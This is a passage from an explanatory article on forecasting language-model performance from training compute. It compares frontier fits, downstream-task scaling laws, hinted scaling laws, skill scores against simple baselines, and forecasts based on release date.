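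The best single score would be a worse target for prediction, because it tends to rise with the number of models people try and can depend on one unusual model. For example, one version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%.

The boundary is an S-curve in log compute, x:

q(x) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

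Here y₀ is the floor and L the height of the rise. Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss to fit this curve near the top of the models' scores, rather than through the middle as ordinary fitting would. The loss adds a penalty of 0.98 for every point by which a model beats the curve and 0.02 for every point by which it falls short. A model above the curve therefore adds 49 times the penalty of a model equally far below it, and the total penalty is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundary was 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

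They split the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning), the share of models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, the share of new models above the boundary exceeded the intended 2%, most clearly in the earliest test. The MATH Level 5 boundary rose mainly at high compute.

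This result doesn't rule out a boundary that is far too high. Such a boundary would have 100% of models under it, which is also within 2 points of 98%. The result does show that no more than about 4% of new models scored above the boundary on the four stable benchmarks. The check on the 2,400 additional models has the same weakness, because it mostly found that the boundary stayed above the best scores.

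The periods also share many base models. For each period, the study counts the models built from every base that developers used at least ten times. Of the 1,115 models counted for early 2025, about nine in ten came from a base that also met this threshold in the previous quarter. Llama-3-8B alone supplied 156 models in one quarter and 197 in the next. Zhang and colleagues also tested only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the study supports forecasts for similar models over the next few months but doesn't test extrapolation to larger amounts of compute.

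The boundaries moved a lot over a longer period. In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates. Some of this increase may come from extra compute, since developers have trained newer models of a given size on more text.

### When forecasts fail

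Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a more negative conclusion. They took existing results on 46 tasks and asked whether each task's score, y, followed a simple function of the model's loss, x:

y = a·e^(cx) + b

A task counted as predictable if its points lay close to this curve, as they did for 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). The other 28 fell into five groups: tasks whose scores fell as models improved, changed direction partway, were noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

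The 39% is the share of tasks where the formula fit the data closely. Lourie and colleagues did not hold out any models and predict their scores, so forecasts might fail on some of those 18 tasks. A different formula might predict some of the other 28, because they include a group with sudden rises that an S-curve describes better. Epoch AI's 2023 test allowed S-curves, so its finding that errors were below 10% on more than half of tasks doesn't contradict the 39% result.

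A comparison of ten tasks that two research projects had both used gives stronger evidence that the trend for one task can change with the set-up. The trend on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give better scores at equal loss.

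### A forecast 300 times beyond the fit

The best counterexample is Marin's registered forecast for the largest Delphi run. The forecast used only runs with at most 1/300 of that run's compute, and an error of 0.2% when extrapolating that far is strong evidence for the trend in loss.

Forecast error depended on the method as well as the models. According to *Meta Models*, Marin's forecasts had a mean error of 0.018 across the seven larger Delphi runs, while a plain fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an error of 0.149. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own curve, a forecast 0.149 too high at 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 14. Standard confidence intervals may give little warning of such a miss. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found in simulations that these intervals are too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute.

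*Universal scaling law* (2026) reports another long extrapolation, for Microsoft's model MAI-Base-2. The forecast extended to about 130 times the compute of the smaller models and came within 0.3% of the final loss. But the fit also included the first three checkpoints of MAI-Base-2, all from the first 23% of training, so this is a weaker test than predicting a model's loss before its training starts.

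The Delphi result and the 39% are compatible because they concern different quantities. Marin predicted loss within one recipe, measured in one way, while Lourie and colleagues examined task scores from models trained on several datasets. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which models with the same loss had the same capability despite differences in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data was the same. Task scores are also hard to forecast when the small models score at the floor, because there is little trend to extrapolate.

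### Using hints to get off the floor

Hinted scaling laws, the method in which van Adrichem and colleagues make a test easier by degrees, deal with the floor directly. Besides part of a worked solution, the help can be the whole solution with some words hidden. Away from the floor, the formula for accuracy at log compute C with an amount of help H is

accuracy = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

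where L and A are the lower and upper limits. Because C and H enter as a sum, one more unit of help always has the same effect as β₂/β₁ more orders of magnitude of compute.

Delphi's models below 10²² FLOP could make little use of a written solution, scoring at most 12% on GSM8K even when they could see all of it. With the stronger-model version, the largest prediction error for the 10²³ FLOP model was 6.6 points, which occurred when van Adrichem and colleagues used only runs with up to 0.03% of that model's compute.

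They also tested four families of post-trained models on competition mathematics (AIME) and Humanity's Last Exam, using parameter count in place of compute. Across these families and Delphi, the hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary S-curve. The hinted forecast was better in 17 of 19 comparisons using written solutions, but these involve at most five different target models. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary S-curve does best. Unlike Marin's forecast of loss, these are back-tests on models whose scores the researchers could already measure. They are good evidence that hints help when small models score near zero, but a forecast registered in advance would be stronger evidence.

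### Comparing compute with simple guesses

A small error means little until one knows how well a simpler method would have done. One comparison is

skill = 1 − (error of the trend / error of the simple method)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 if the trend does no better than the simple method and negative if it does worse.

The simplest method is to predict no change from the last observed value. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which compares ways to forecast training runs, includes this method among its baselines. Loss on the curve of Hoffmann and colleagues falls from 2.42 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 1.99 at 10²³, so predicting no change would give an error of 22%. If Delphi's loss fell by a similar proportion, an error of 0.2% would correspond to a skill of about 0.99.

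Ordinary curves for benchmark scores can do much worse. An S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which scored near zero on AIME, predicted almost 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters. That model scored 12%, so the S-curve was wrong by 88 points. Predicting no change would have been wrong by about 12 points, which gives the S-curve a skill of about −6. The hinted forecast was wrong by 3 points.

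Zhang and colleagues compared their S-shaped boundary, which depends on compute, with a constant that ignores it. On models from the following period, the boundary had a pinball loss of 0.00493, 21% lower than the constant's 0.00623. A step function with one constant for each band of compute reached 0.00500, so nearly all of the improvement came from using compute at all rather than from the S-shape.

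Release date is a harder baseline to beat for leading models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used either training compute or release date to predict a general capability factor and Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. Every combination had an R² above 0.91. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecasts from date alone, with frontier capability rising by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That forecast needs no compute estimates, so a compute trend is worth the extra work only if it predicts more accurately.

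Telling the two apart requires models that depart from the usual growth in compute. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in compute really adds 8 points, better recipes add 6 points a year, and compute grows 4.17-fold a year. The table shows what lines fitted to past models would predict for three new models.

| New model | True gain (points) | Prediction from compute | Prediction from date |
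|---|---|---|---|
| One year later, 4.17 times the compute | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| One year later, same compute | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Same date, ten times the compute | 8 | 17.7 | 0 |

Both lines would pass a test on models like the first, however many models were tested. The Claude models of 2026 are more like the second. If McCandlish is right about their compute, some of them advanced the frontier with less compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, so a line based on compute alone would have predicted that those models would be no more capable than Grok-3.
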